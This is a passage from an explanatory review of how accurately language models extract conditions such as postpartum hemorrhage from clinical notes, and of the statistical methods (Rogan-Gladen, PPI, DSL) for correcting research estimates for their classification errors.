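The table compares these results with Flan-T5's for a direct mention of hemorrhage. Because prevalence differed between the test sets, the last column shows PPV recalculated as if one in ten decisions involved a true case, assuming sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

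| Task | Model | Prevalence in the test | Sensitivity | PPV | PPV at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of postpartum hemorrhage, per note | Flan-T5 | 31% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 17 multiple sclerosis features, per note | GPT-5.2 | 17% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Crohn's bowel complications, per note | GPT-4, three examples | about 24% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Crohn's bowel complications, per patient | GPT-4, three examples | about 32% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
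| Severe diarrhea, per patient and period | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

For Crohn's disease, the last column gives the share of complication-free notes or patients that the model labeled correctly. The figures in the paper's "specificity" column match predictive values instead. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't rank the models. The two lowest rows are the ones where the model had to judge a patient from many notes instead of one.

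Larghero and colleagues tested 12 open models and 20 published rules based on insurance claims on 309 cancer patients with a code for interstitial lung disease. Two lung specialists had decided which patients really had it. From the notes alone, Qwen3-32B flagged 49.2 percent of the patients with a PPV of 0.789. The best rule that didn't depend on a specialist's code flagged 51.1 percent with a PPV of 0.646. The abstract doesn't include sensitivity, but both methods judged the same patients, so their counts can be compared directly. The model found about 120 true cases with 32 false alarms, and the rule found about 102 with 56. Picking one of the 36 combinations of model and input they tried favors a lucky result, but PPV across all 36 was on average 14.3 percentage points above the rule's.

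*LLM-MINE* (Shao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model, to find signs of dementia in hospital discharge notes. Nobody reviewed the charts, so the study could not report sensitivity or PPV. It instead tested whether the signs were more common in patients with a dementia code than in patients without one. They mostly were, but the raw counts are hard to believe. The model reported trouble remembering recent events in 648 of 1,000 notes from patients with no dementia code or drug, and missed appointments in 799. The prompt had the model choose from a list of signs, and the software kept any sign reported in any chunk of a note, which would explain many false positives. A difference between groups can remain despite many such errors, so it is weak evidence that the individual answers are right.

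### Zero-shot models and models trained on labeled notes

The most thorough comparison comes from psychiatry. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (October 2026), Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues tested 11 open models on Spanish notes from a hospital in Manizales, Colombia. Two clinicians had marked 136 psychiatric concepts in 2,000 documents. The team scored the models on the 109 concepts that were common enough to evaluate, using 358 documents for testing and most of the rest for training.

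| Method | F1, averaged over concepts |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 11 models | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Few-shot, up to five example phrases per concept | 0.20 to 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,477 labeled documents | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Hand-built search patterns (88 concepts) | 0.85 |

The zero-shot models found most of the concepts but also produced many false positives. Mistral-small, the best of them, had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a PPV of 0.57, and fine-tuning raised these to 0.85 and 0.90. The older method, a set of patterns built from the same labeled notes, beat every model that had not been fine-tuned.

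Some of this gap comes from how the clinicians defined the concepts, not from how well the model reads. A zero-shot prompt that only names a concept, such as "poor insight", doesn't show the model which cases these two clinicians counted, while 1,477 labeled documents do. Five example phrases raised Mistral-small's score from 0.60 to 0.74. Carefully defining each concept in the prompt might have closed more of the gap, but Frydman-Gani and colleagues did not test this.

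Fine-tuning helps only when there is enough training data. In the multiple sclerosis study, Hier and colleagues fine-tuned a medical language model of the older BERT type on 80 notes at a time. Its average F1 was 0.17, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that ran on a desktop computer without fine-tuning. Eighty notes contain very few examples of a rare feature such as difficulty swallowing.

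Training helps less on narrowly defined fields. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) compared five open zero-shot models with a trained system on lung cancer pathology reports. The zero-shot models had a sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.96 and an overall F1 of 0.83 to 0.89. The trained system did better on most fields, but the best zero-shot model matched it at 0.99 on tumor type, which pathologists name in standard terms.

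A trained model may also do worse at a new hospital, since it has learned patterns specific to the one it was trained on. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at a second Colombian psychiatric hospital. F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16, and the smaller models lost most, but every model still did better there than it had without training. Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, trained a system on patients from 11 US centers and tested it on a twelfth. It matched the clinicians' lists of symptoms better than an older trained program did (0.70 against 0.58 on a similarity scale).

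### Open and closed models

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, and four closed models, which run on the developer's computers or a cloud service. Each model read 380 notes from two US hospitals and answered a separate yes/no question about each of 29 conditions. The paper appeared in November 2026, but none of the models is newer than early 2025.

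| Model | Type | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | closed | 0.667 | 0.788 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 0.609 | 0.831 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.756 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2 72B | open | 0.685 | 0.767 | 0.724 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 0.759 | 0.544 | 0.634 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | open | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.263 |

The best open models matched the closed ones on F1, but Llama 3.3 found more of the cases and GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the very small model in the last row, answered yes to almost everything, so its PPV equals the prevalence, 15.1 percent. Among the open models, larger size improved PPV but had little effect on sensitivity.

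None of the 46 models got far above an F1 of 0.72, which seems low for questions such as whether a patient has diabetes. The reference labels may be part of the reason. A medical student labeled one hospital's notes and a first-year radiology resident labeled the other's. A senior radiologist spot-checked the labels, but no note had two independent readers. Scores also varied considerably by condition, with the closed models averaging about 0.93 on hypertension and 0.77 on drug abuse, which only nine of the 380 notes recorded.

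Open and commercial models perform similarly on shorter and more regular documents. *Who labels best?*, a study of CT scan reports on blood clots in the lung, reports F1 scores of up to 0.98 for both open models and versions of GPT-4, compared with 0.81 for a rule-based program. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested how well 17 open and commercial systems could compute this index, a standard score of a patient's other illnesses, from German diagnosis lists. The best system's score matched an expert panel's exactly for 78.5 percent of the lists.

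The gap was wider in the multiple sclerosis study, where the average PPV across the features was 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B. But this compares a large closed model from late 2025 with a small open one from 2024. A hospital with a few good graphics cards can run open models several times that size.

### Repeated runs, prompt wording and model versions

Many language models choose each token partly at random, so the same note can get different answers in different runs. The Rett syndrome team ran its pipeline three times with the default settings. Between any two runs, the final yes-or-no answer changed on seven to nine of 2,260 notes, or about 0.4 percent. None of these changes altered a patient's result, because a period counts as positive if any of its notes is positive, and the affected periods had other positive notes. If a condition appeared in only one note, a changed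 answer on that note would change the patient's result.

Prompt wording made a larger difference. The team tried five wordings on the same 183 periods.

| What the prompt counted as diarrhea | Sensitivity | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any documented diarrhea | 0.787 | 0.514 | 75.2% |
| Diarrhea not under control | 0.660 | 0.596 | 79.6% |
| Diarrhea causing concern or a change in treatment | 0.638 | 0.714 | 84.2% |

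The other two wordings added explicit rules about diarrhea that had resolved or had another cause, and scored slightly lower than the versions without those rules. The three wordings in the table define three different conditions, and accuracy was highest for the one closest to what the clinicians had in mind. None of the differences between prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The team chose the best-scoring prompt on the same labels it used for scoring, so 84.2 percent is probably somewhat too high.

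Hier and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with different definition lengths, rule lengths and randomness settings, and they call the effect of wording modest. Average F1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.64, and average sensitivity ranged from 0.58 to 0.67. The test used ten notes, which would contain roughly 28 positive labels. That is enough to rule out a large drop in performance but not a difference of several points. The scores are also so far below the 0.80 on all 100 notes that they are weak evidence about the full task.

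Replacing one version of a model with the next can change how many diagnoses it reports, even when F1 stays nearly the same. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 70 billion parameters, had F1 scores of 0.708 and 0.712. But sensitivity rose from 0.674 to 0.785 and PPV fell from 0.746 to 0.651, so the newer version gave about 2,010 positive answers on the same notes, compared with about 1,505 from the older one. A hospital that switched from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 would see about a third more diagnoses with no change in its patients. From Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, both with 72 billion parameters, positive answers fell by about a fifth.

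A hospital can keep using the same version of an open model by saving its file, but the provider of a closed model decides how long each version stays available. The Rett team developed its pipeline on one build of Claude Opus 4.6, and the platform withdrew that build before the final tests. The team had to use a later build and could not reproduce its earlier results exactly. It had also updated the notes and the treatment dates by then, so it is unclear how much of the change in scores came from the model.

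### Languages and patient groups

Most of the evidence comes from English text. More than 80 percent of the studies in Sakai and Lam's review, which ends in 2024, used it. The low zero-shot scores on Spanish psychiatric notes may be partly due to the language, but the team had no English notes for comparison, and psychiatric concepts are hard to define precisely in any language.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested three open zero-shot models on notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi that each belonged to one of six categories. The best F1 among them was 0.22 in English, 0.33 in Hindi and 0.17 in Punjabi, while guessing at random among six equally common categories would score about 0.17. Trained models did far better on the same notes. The best zero-shot score was higher in Hindi than in English, although these models have seen much more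 English, which suggests that the categories were more of a problem than the language.

Training on labeled notes also worked well in Japanese, a language very different from English. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a PPV of 0.92 on 36 test documents, while two older Japanese BERT-type models scored 0.82 to 0.84 on both measures.

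Scores can also differ between groups of patients within one hospital, for example if doctors write shorter notes about women who need an interpreter. Mukherjee and colleagues report results by condition, and Hier and colleagues by feature, but neither paper's main tables report them by age, sex or race. The test sets are also too small to measure such differences well. Suppose a tenth of the women in the hemorrhage test set belonged to some group. They would account for about 36 of the notes that mention a hemorrhage. If Flan-T5 found 32 of the 36, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.74 to 0.97, which is too wide to reveal a ten-point gap between that group and the rest.

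### Errors that a better model could not remove

Some of these errors are misreadings. Of the 83 false alarms in the multiple sclerosis study, 16 came from statements such as "No ataxia", which the model took as evidence of ataxia. Six more came from past problems, such as earlier depression, that it treated as current. Flan-T5 also misread the later hemorrhage notes when it missed 21 drugs that the annotators found in the same text. A stronger model, or in some cases a clearer prompt, should prevent most of these errors.

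The errors in the Rett syndrome study look different. Of the pipeline's 29 disagreements with the clinicians, 14 were about what counts as a case. In 12, the evidence was in a note from the neighboring six-month period. In the other three, none of the notes that the pipeline searched for that period recorded any diarrhea, perhaps because the family had reported it by phone or through the patient portal. No model could get those three right from the same notes, and the same is true of the hemorrhage summaries that don't record a blood loss. The team assigned the causes of the disagreements by a fixed rule based on where the evidence was. The rule had no category for notes that the model misread, so some of the 14 may be misreadings.

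Missing dates can harm results as much as missing symptoms can. The Rett pipeline at first counted each patient's six-month periods from the day a doctor ordered trofinetide. Pharmacies, insurers and a slow increase in dose often delayed the real start, and one family gave the first documented dose more than two years after the order. Counting from the first documented dose moved the starting point by a median of 116 days. The records had no reliable start date for nine of the 108 patients.

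## What classification errors do to research findings

Any model will make some errors, and their effect on a study depends on the research question. If a model misses a quarter of all hemorrhages, counting the cases it flags gives the wrong incidence, but a comparison of two drugs based on the same flags can still be exactly right.

### Estimating how common a condition is

The share of records that a model flags is the apparent rate. It mixes the true cases that the model found with its false positives:

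apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model flags 4 percent of deliveries and has a sensitivity of 0.75.

| Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.75 | 5.3% |
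| 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.74 | 4.1% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.72 | 1.4% |
| 0.96 | 0.00 / 0.71 | 0% |

Each change of 0.01 in specificity shifts the estimated rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Sensitivity matters much less here, since raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 at a specificity of 0.99 lowers the estimate only from 4.1 to 3.6 percent. At a specificity of 0.96, false positives account for every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative rate, which indicates that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

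Researchers therefore need to know specificity very precisely. If reviewers read 1,000 notes without a hemorrhage and find that the model flagged ten of them, the interval for specificity runs from about 0.982 to 0.995. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.7 percent, even if the sensitivity of 0.75 were exact. When Flan-T5 was asked about a direct mention of hemorrhage, its measured specificity was 0.963. At that specificity, an apparent rate of 4 percent would mean a true rate of 0.4 percent, and the uncertainty in the specificity allows anything from 0 to 1.8 percent.

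The blood-loss rule has the opposite problem, because its specificity is very high but its sensitivity is unknown. It correctly flagged about 1.6 percent of the women, which implies an incidence of about 2 percent if its sensitivity was 0.75 and more than 6 percent if it was 0.25.

The same error can affect trends over time. The share of coded notes that recorded a blood loss rose from 18 to 87 percent between the two periods that Alsentzer and colleagues sampled. The rule would find more hemorrhages in the later period even if hemorrhages had not become more common. Correcting for this requires a separate estimate of sensitivity for each period, because a model's errors can change over time, as they did in the Rett syndrome study.

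### Comparing two groups

The table shows three invented comparisons, each with 10,000 women in group A and 10,000 in group B.

| | False positives in both groups | No false positives | Unequal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, A and B | 6% and 3% | 6% and 3% | 5% and 5% |
| Sensitivity, A and B | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women flagged, A and B | 762 and 531 | 480 and 240 | 450 and 300 |
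| True risk ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Apparent risk ratio | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In the first comparison, the model finds 480 true cases in group A and 240 in group B, which is the correct 2-to-1 ratio. But it also flags 282 women in A and 291 in B who had no hemorrhage. Adding nearly the same number of false positives to both groups pulls the ratio toward 1. Specificity has to be very high to prevent this. At 0.99 the apparent ratio is 1.7, and at 0.999 it is 1.96.

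Without false positives, each group loses a fifth of its cases, so the ratio stays at 2.0. In *Real-World Data* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells companies using health records in drug applications that high specificity may matter more than high sensitivity for a risk ratio, as long as the errors are equally common in both groups. Low sensitivity still makes the estimate less precise because there are fewer cases to count.

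Missed cases do, however, shrink a risk difference. In the second comparison, group A has 30 more hemorrhages per 1,000 women than group B, but the flags show only 24 more. Estimating how many hemorrhages a drug causes or prevents therefore requires knowing the sensitivity, even when there are no false positives.

Reviewers can also remove the false positives by hand. In the first comparison, they would read the 1,293 flagged notes, keep the 720 true cases and recover the ratio of 2.0. For rare outcomes, FDA suggests starting with a definition broad enough to catch nearly every case, then checking every record it flags. Measuring a single PPV for both groups together would not correct the ratio. The PPV is 63 percent in A and 45 percent in B, and multiplying both counts by the same average leaves the ratio at 1.4.

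In the third comparison, the two groups have the same risk, and the apparent difference comes entirely from the notes. This could easily happen if group A gave birth at a hospital where a template prompts doctors to enter the blood loss, and group B at one where doctors write only two lines. Flan-T5 found 94 percent of the drugs used against bleeding in the older notes and 67 percent in the later ones. In a study of those two periods, doctors would appear to have cut their use of the drugs by more than a quarter, even if their practice had not changed.

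Treatment can change how thoroughly doctors document a patient's condition. A doctor who has prescribed a new drug may watch the patient more closely and record problems that would otherwise go unmentioned. The FDA considers the direction of this kind of bias hard to predict and recommends hiding each patient's treatment from chart reviewers.

If the same notes supply both the treatment and the outcome, the errors in the two can be linked. Suppose that half of 10,000 women had their labor induced and that 5 percent had a hemorrhage, whether induced or not. Half of the notes are thorough, and the model finds 90 percent of the inductions and 90 percent of the hemorrhages in them. The other half are brief, and it finds only 50 percent of each. Women with a recorded induction are then more likely to have thorough notes, so the model finds a hemorrhage in 3.8 percent of them and in 3.3 percent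 of the others, an apparent risk ratio of 1.13. The linked errors have created this false association, whereas errors in only the treatment or only the outcome would tend to hide a real one.

Missed cases also bias the results more when the model labels the treatment instead of the outcome, because treated patients whom the model misses end up in the comparison group. If half of the women received a drug that raises their risk from 3 to 6 percent, and the model finds only 80 percent of them, the measured risk ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7 even with no false positives. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studied treatments labeled by a language model and found that, in its application, removing the missed treatments eliminated all of the bias, while removing the false positives eliminated none. It recommends having people who don't know the outcome check records from both the treated and the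 untreated groups.

Some researchers use a model's labels to test another program, such as one that predicts hemorrhage. Suppose 3 percent of 10,000 women have a hemorrhage and the predictor is perfect. If the labels catch every case but have a specificity of 0.97, they mark 300 real hemorrhages and 291 false ones. The predictor flags only the 300 real ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.51. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports the same pattern for rare conditions in simulations. For common conditions, its simulations show that cases missing from the labels make a good predictor's specificity look too low.

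### Finding patients for a cohort

A researcher comparing two treatments for hemorrhage mainly needs a group in which nearly every woman had a hemorrhage. With a PPV of 0.95, one woman in twenty in the group did not have one. Missed cases only make the group smaller, as long as the missed women resemble the ones the model found.

The patients a classifier correctly identifies often differ from the full group of patients with the condition. In Butwick and colleagues' data on cesarean deliveries, billing codes for hemorrhage identified 62 percent of the women who lost at least 1,500 mL of blood, but only about 19 percent of those who lost between 1,000 and 1,500 mL. As a result, 46 percent of the correctly coded women had lost 1,500 mL or more, compared with 21 percent of all women above 1,000 mL. A study of the coded women would exaggerate how often a hemorrhage leads to a transfusion or hysterectomy,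 even after removing every false positive. A rule based on recorded blood loss instead selects women whose doctors wrote down a volume, and they may come disproportionately from particular years or hospitals.

Comparisons within the cohort are less distorted, but still not exact. Suppose that 10 percent of women on drug A and 20 percent of women on drug B need a transfusion, and that a transfusion raises a woman's chance of being flagged from 40 to 80 percent. Among the flagged women, 18 percent of those on A and 33 percent of those on B had a transfusion. Both rates are far too high, and the ratio between them has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8.

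The FDA accepts that a high positive predictive value (PPV) may be enough when a definition misses very few cases, but it considers PPV alone inadequate for common outcomes.

### Combining many model labels with a few expert labels

The Rogan-Gladen formula needs sensitivity and specificity. Newer methods measure the model's overall error directly. Researchers run the model on every note, have experts label a random sample, and use the sample to see how far the model's count is off. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the estimate is

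true rate ≈ model's rate in all notes − (model's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

Suppose a model flags 4.0 percent of 100,000 unreviewed notes for hemorrhage. Experts label another 1,000 notes, chosen at random. The model and the experts both mark 34 of these, the model alone marks 8, and the experts alone mark 16. In the sample, the model's rate is therefore 4.2 percent and the experts' is 5.0 percent, so the corrected estimate is 4.0 − (4.2 − 5.0) = 4.8 percent.

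*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that because the sample is random, the model's rate in the sample and its rate in all the notes have the same expected value. On average, the two rates cancel out and leave the experts' rate, no matter how poor the model is. A good model makes the estimate more precise.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 4.0% | 3.9–4.1% |
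| 1,000 expert labels only | 5.0% | 3.6–6.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen, with the sample's sensitivity and specificity | 4.7% | 3.4–6.0% |
| PPI | 4.8% | 3.8–5.8% |
| PPI++ | 4.8% | 3.9–5.8% |

The interval for the model alone is narrow only because it doesn't account for the model's errors. PPI gives an interval about as narrow as 1,950 expert labels would without a model. Its advantage over using the expert labels alone depends on how often the model and the experts disagree. Here they disagree on 24 notes in 1,000. If they disagreed on 60 in 1,000, the PPI interval would be wider than the one from the expert labels alone.

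PPI++ avoids this by giving the model's labels an adjustable weight λ:

true rate ≈ experts' rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in all notes − model's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the model, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best weight in the example is about 0.79. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes/no labels. They studied models that grade other models' answers, but the same mathematics applies here. The Rogan-Gladen formula is useful when the only expert labels come from an enriched sample, as in the hemorrhage study, if the sensitivity and specificity measured in that sample also hold for ordinary notes.

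Design-based supervised learning (DSL) makes the correction record by record, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. For a simple rate, each note gets a corrected label:

corrected label = model's label + (R / ρ) × (expert's label − model's label)

R is 1 if an expert reviewed the note and 0 if not, and ρ is the probability that the note was chosen for review. Suppose the experts reviewed 1,000 of the 100,000 notes, so that ρ is 0.01, and found the same 16 missed cases and 8 false positives. Each reviewed note that the model missed gets a corrected label of 100, and each reviewed false positive gets −99. All other notes keep the model's label. The model labeled 4,000 notes positive, so the corrected total is 4,000 + 16 × 100 − 8 × 100 = 4,800, or 4.8 percent of the notes. The corrected labels make no sense for an individual woman, but their totals and averages are unbiased.

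In the full method, researchers also use the expert labels to train a predictor that improves on the model's labels, and apply the correction inside the regression's equations. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that DSL's estimates center on the true value even if the model's labels are badly wrong. The probabilities ρ can differ between notes as long as researchers know them, so they can use the weighted sampling of flagged and unflagged notes needed to estimate sensitivity. They could also use a phenotype score, like the one Wang and colleagues built for anaphylaxis, to choose which notes experts review more often.

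Comparisons between groups need a separate correction for each group. In the example of two groups with the same 5 percent risk, the model-based estimates were 4.5 percent in A and 3.0 percent in B. Separate corrections add 0.5 points to A and 2.0 points to B, bringing both to 5 percent. A single average correction would add 1.25 points to each, giving 5.75 and 4.25 percent and a ratio of 1.35, even though the true ratio is 1. But group corrections are uncertain when cases are rare. With 500 expert labels in each group, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.76 to 1.32, so a study of this size could not rule out a 25 percent difference in risk.

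All of these methods depend on clinicians reviewing randomly selected charts. If they review whichever charts are convenient, the correction reflects the model's errors on those charts only. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) addresses this by modeling how charts came to be in the reviewed sample, but a researcher can't easily check whether this selection model is right. The methods also treat the experts as correct, so they reproduce any error in the reference standard, such as a midwife's underestimate of blood loss.

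Expert labels can take a long time to produce. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) reports that four reviewers needed six months to check a short list of variables for 100 patients. Looking for one blood volume in a discharge summary takes far less time.

### How well the corrections work

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested what happens when researchers use model-labeled text in regressions. When no effect existed, uncorrected regressions still found one 30 to 38 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent. Mixing some human labels into the model's labels did not help. DSL substantially reduced these false findings, and a related method called CDI brought them down to 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings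 and missed or reversed effects.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports better results for the corrections. On four sets of short English or German texts, estimates from both PPI and DSL were closer on average to those from a reference regression than estimates from a small number of expert labels alone. DSL did better than PPI overall, but its performance varied more across datasets. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping the model's probabilities, rather than only its most likely answer, can make such estimates more precise.

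Published tests on hospital notes are hard to find. The closest is *From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay and colleagues, 2024), which used verbal autopsies. In a verbal autopsy, researchers interview a relative of someone who died to work out the cause of death, usually in places where most people die outside the health system. A project in India, the Philippines, Tanzania and Mexico had established the true causes. For one Indian site, Fan and colleagues kept 20 percent of the true causes, replaced the rest with predictions, and estimated how the cause of death varied with age. They extended PPI++ to handle five categories of cause.

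The corrected estimates matched those from the true causes whichever classifier made the predictions, including zero-shot GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time. F1 did not predict how accurate the uncorrected estimates were. A classifier with an F1 of 0.74, the highest of the five, gave estimates far from the truth, while one with the lowest, 0.66, came fairly close. The correction is encouraging, but 20 percent is a lot of expert labels. For 100,000 deliveries, experts would have to review 20,000.

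Researchers nevertheless use F1 to decide whether extracted data are good enough. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a study of AI that reads prostate scans, plans a chart review of at least 200 patients and flags any variable with an F1 below 0.80. The team will then drop the variable, correct it by hand, or keep it and test how much its errors affect the results. The last option is the most informative because very different errors can produce the same F1. A sensitivity of 0.67 with a PPV of 1 and a sensitivity of 1 with a PPV of 0.67 both give an F1 of 0.80. If the true risks in two groups are 6 and 3 percent, the apparent risk ratio is 2.0 in the first case and about 1.55 in the second.

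The same question arises on a much larger scale in BIFAP, a Spanish database for drug-safety research with more than 2 billion free-text records from 30 million patients. *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, by Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, describes a system that searches these records for suicide, suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts, which diagnosis codes often miss. More than 70 regular expressions first select records that may be relevant. Experts reviewed 5,040 texts that a language model had labeled, and the team fine-tuned its models on the reviewed texts. A small, fast model classifies each record and passes low-confidence cases to a larger model or a person.

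The preliminary F1 scores of 0.968 for completed suicide and 0.931 for suicidal thoughts are not enough for a drug-safety study. The regular expressions may miss some cases before any model sees them, and the experts started from a model's labels, which could have influenced them. The system was least certain about records unrelated to suicide. Misclassifying those records produces false positives, which pull a risk ratio toward 1 and could hide a dangerous drug. The fast model sent 9 percent of records to the larger model or human reviewers. At that rate, 2 billion records would leave 180 million to check, and the team acknowledges that people could not review that many.

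### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

FDA's guidance on health records and insurance claims, final since July 2024, is not legally binding and sets no minimum sensitivity, specificity or PPV. FDA expects companies to validate the outcome and considers checking every patient's record the most rigorous way. Where that isn't feasible, a company can check every flagged record or measure how well the outcome definition performs in a sample. According to Citeline's *Real-World Data*, a trade-press report, the final version differs from the 2021 draft by letting the amount of checking depend on how certain the answer must be and how much errors could affect it.

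The sample should be large enough, representative of the study's patients, and chosen by a method that the company can justify, such as random or stratified sampling. Results from an earlier study are acceptable, ideally one that used the same data source and similar patients. FDA also recommends a quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how much the measured errors could change the study's result, as in the examples of groups A and B. If errors in classifying the treatment and the outcome may be linked, companies may need to measure performance separately for treated and untreated patients.

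For AI that extracts facts from notes, FDA wants the study protocol to describe the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised it, and the validation metrics. The guidance doesn't cover prompts or model version changes. In January 2025, FDA issued separate draft guidance on AI used to produce evidence on drug safety, effectiveness or quality, and Drug Discovery News still listed it as a draft in 2026. The need for a final version is growing. FDA officials said in June 2026 that more companies were submitting evidence that combines AI with routine health data, according to *DIA*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

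Journals and researchers use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM, published in January 2025, covers studies of language models in health care and has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. These include which model and version the researchers used, how they wrote the prompts, and how they chose the settings. STARD-AI, published in September 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and adds or changes 18 items in the older STARD 2015 checklist. Neither guideline sets a minimum score.

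The older STARD items are the most useful for correcting a research result. Under them, authors should report their method of selecting patients, the reference standard, their handling of uncertain cases, and the full table of true and false positives and negatives. For the hemorrhage diagnosis, the true-negative and false-negative cells would be empty, because nobody reviewed the unflagged notes.

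## Use in patient care and quality reporting

Researchers estimating how common a condition is can correct the estimate for a model's average errors. This correction doesn't show which individual flags are wrong, and hospital staff act on one patient at a time. The accuracy required depends on what staff do with a flag and how soon they must do it.

### Why a discharge summary comes too late

The method in the 2023 study can't guide treatment of the bleeding that a discharge summary describes. Most hemorrhages begin within an hour or two of the birth, but doctors write the summary when the woman is about to go home, after staff have already given the drugs or transfusion that the model extracts. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's press release about the study, however, senior author Vesela Kovacheva says the approach "could be used to help guide real-time medical decision making".

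To guide treatment, a model would need text written while the woman is bleeding, such as nurses' entries or the anesthesia record. Staff often write these up after the emergency, and Woo and colleagues list the delay between events and finished notes as a limitation of predicting from text. A calibrated drape and a blood pressure cuff already provide the measurements that WHO's definition requires, and do so sooner.

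A summary could still help in the woman's next pregnancy, since an earlier hemorrhage raises the risk of another. In the notes that Woo and colleagues used for training, their model found a previous hemorrhage in only 120 of 15,399 pregnancies. About 9,080 of these women had given birth before. If 7.3 percent of them had hemorrhaged, as in the current deliveries, the total would have been over 600. Prenatal notes may therefore leave out most past hemorrhages, and a model that reads old discharge summaries could find some of them before the next delivery.

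### Finding charts for people to review

The safest use of a model's flag is to prompt someone to read the chart. Screening this way needs high sensitivity, because nobody reads the unflagged charts. False positives add reading time, and on average reviewers read 1/PPV charts for each true case they find.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 births a year, with one summary each, and 150 of the summaries (3 percent) mention a hemorrhage. The table gives the expected results for Flan-T5 and the regular expression, assuming their sensitivity and specificity are the same in ordinary notes as in the Massachusetts test set.

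| | Flan-T5 | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity | 0.881, 0.963 | 0.732, 0.986 |
| Hemorrhages found | 132 | 110 |
| Hemorrhages missed | 18 | 40 |
| Charts to read | 311 | 178 |
| Charts per true case | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Using Flan-T5 instead of the pattern means reading 133 more charts to find 22 more women, or six charts for each additional woman. At six minutes a chart, reviewing every chart Flan-T5 flags would take 31 hours a year, compared with 500 hours to read every summary. Most hospitals would probably accept that workload. Reviewers would also read fewer charts per case if the condition were more common. If 7.3 percent of the summaries mentioned a hemorrhage, they would read 1.5 flagged charts per case.

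A study of US veterans' hospitals, *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, screened for infections after doctors implanted pacemakers and similar heart devices. An older machine learning tool scored 12,927 procedures, and people reviewed the 334 with at least a 10 percent probability of infection. The team then tested a language model as an aid on 50 infected and 50 uninfected cases. It correctly identified all 50 uninfected cases and detected every infection, but in seven cases it got the timing wrong or linked the infection to the wrong procedure. Sensitivity for a fully correct answer was 82 percent. Reviewers would not have seen any infection that the first tool scored below 10 percent.

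### Quality reporting

The US agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), scores hospitals on their treatment of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The measure, SEP-1, has 63 steps and affects what hospitals are paid. Under the usual process, the University of California, San Diego health system reports only 20 cases a month, about four months after the patients went home (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*).

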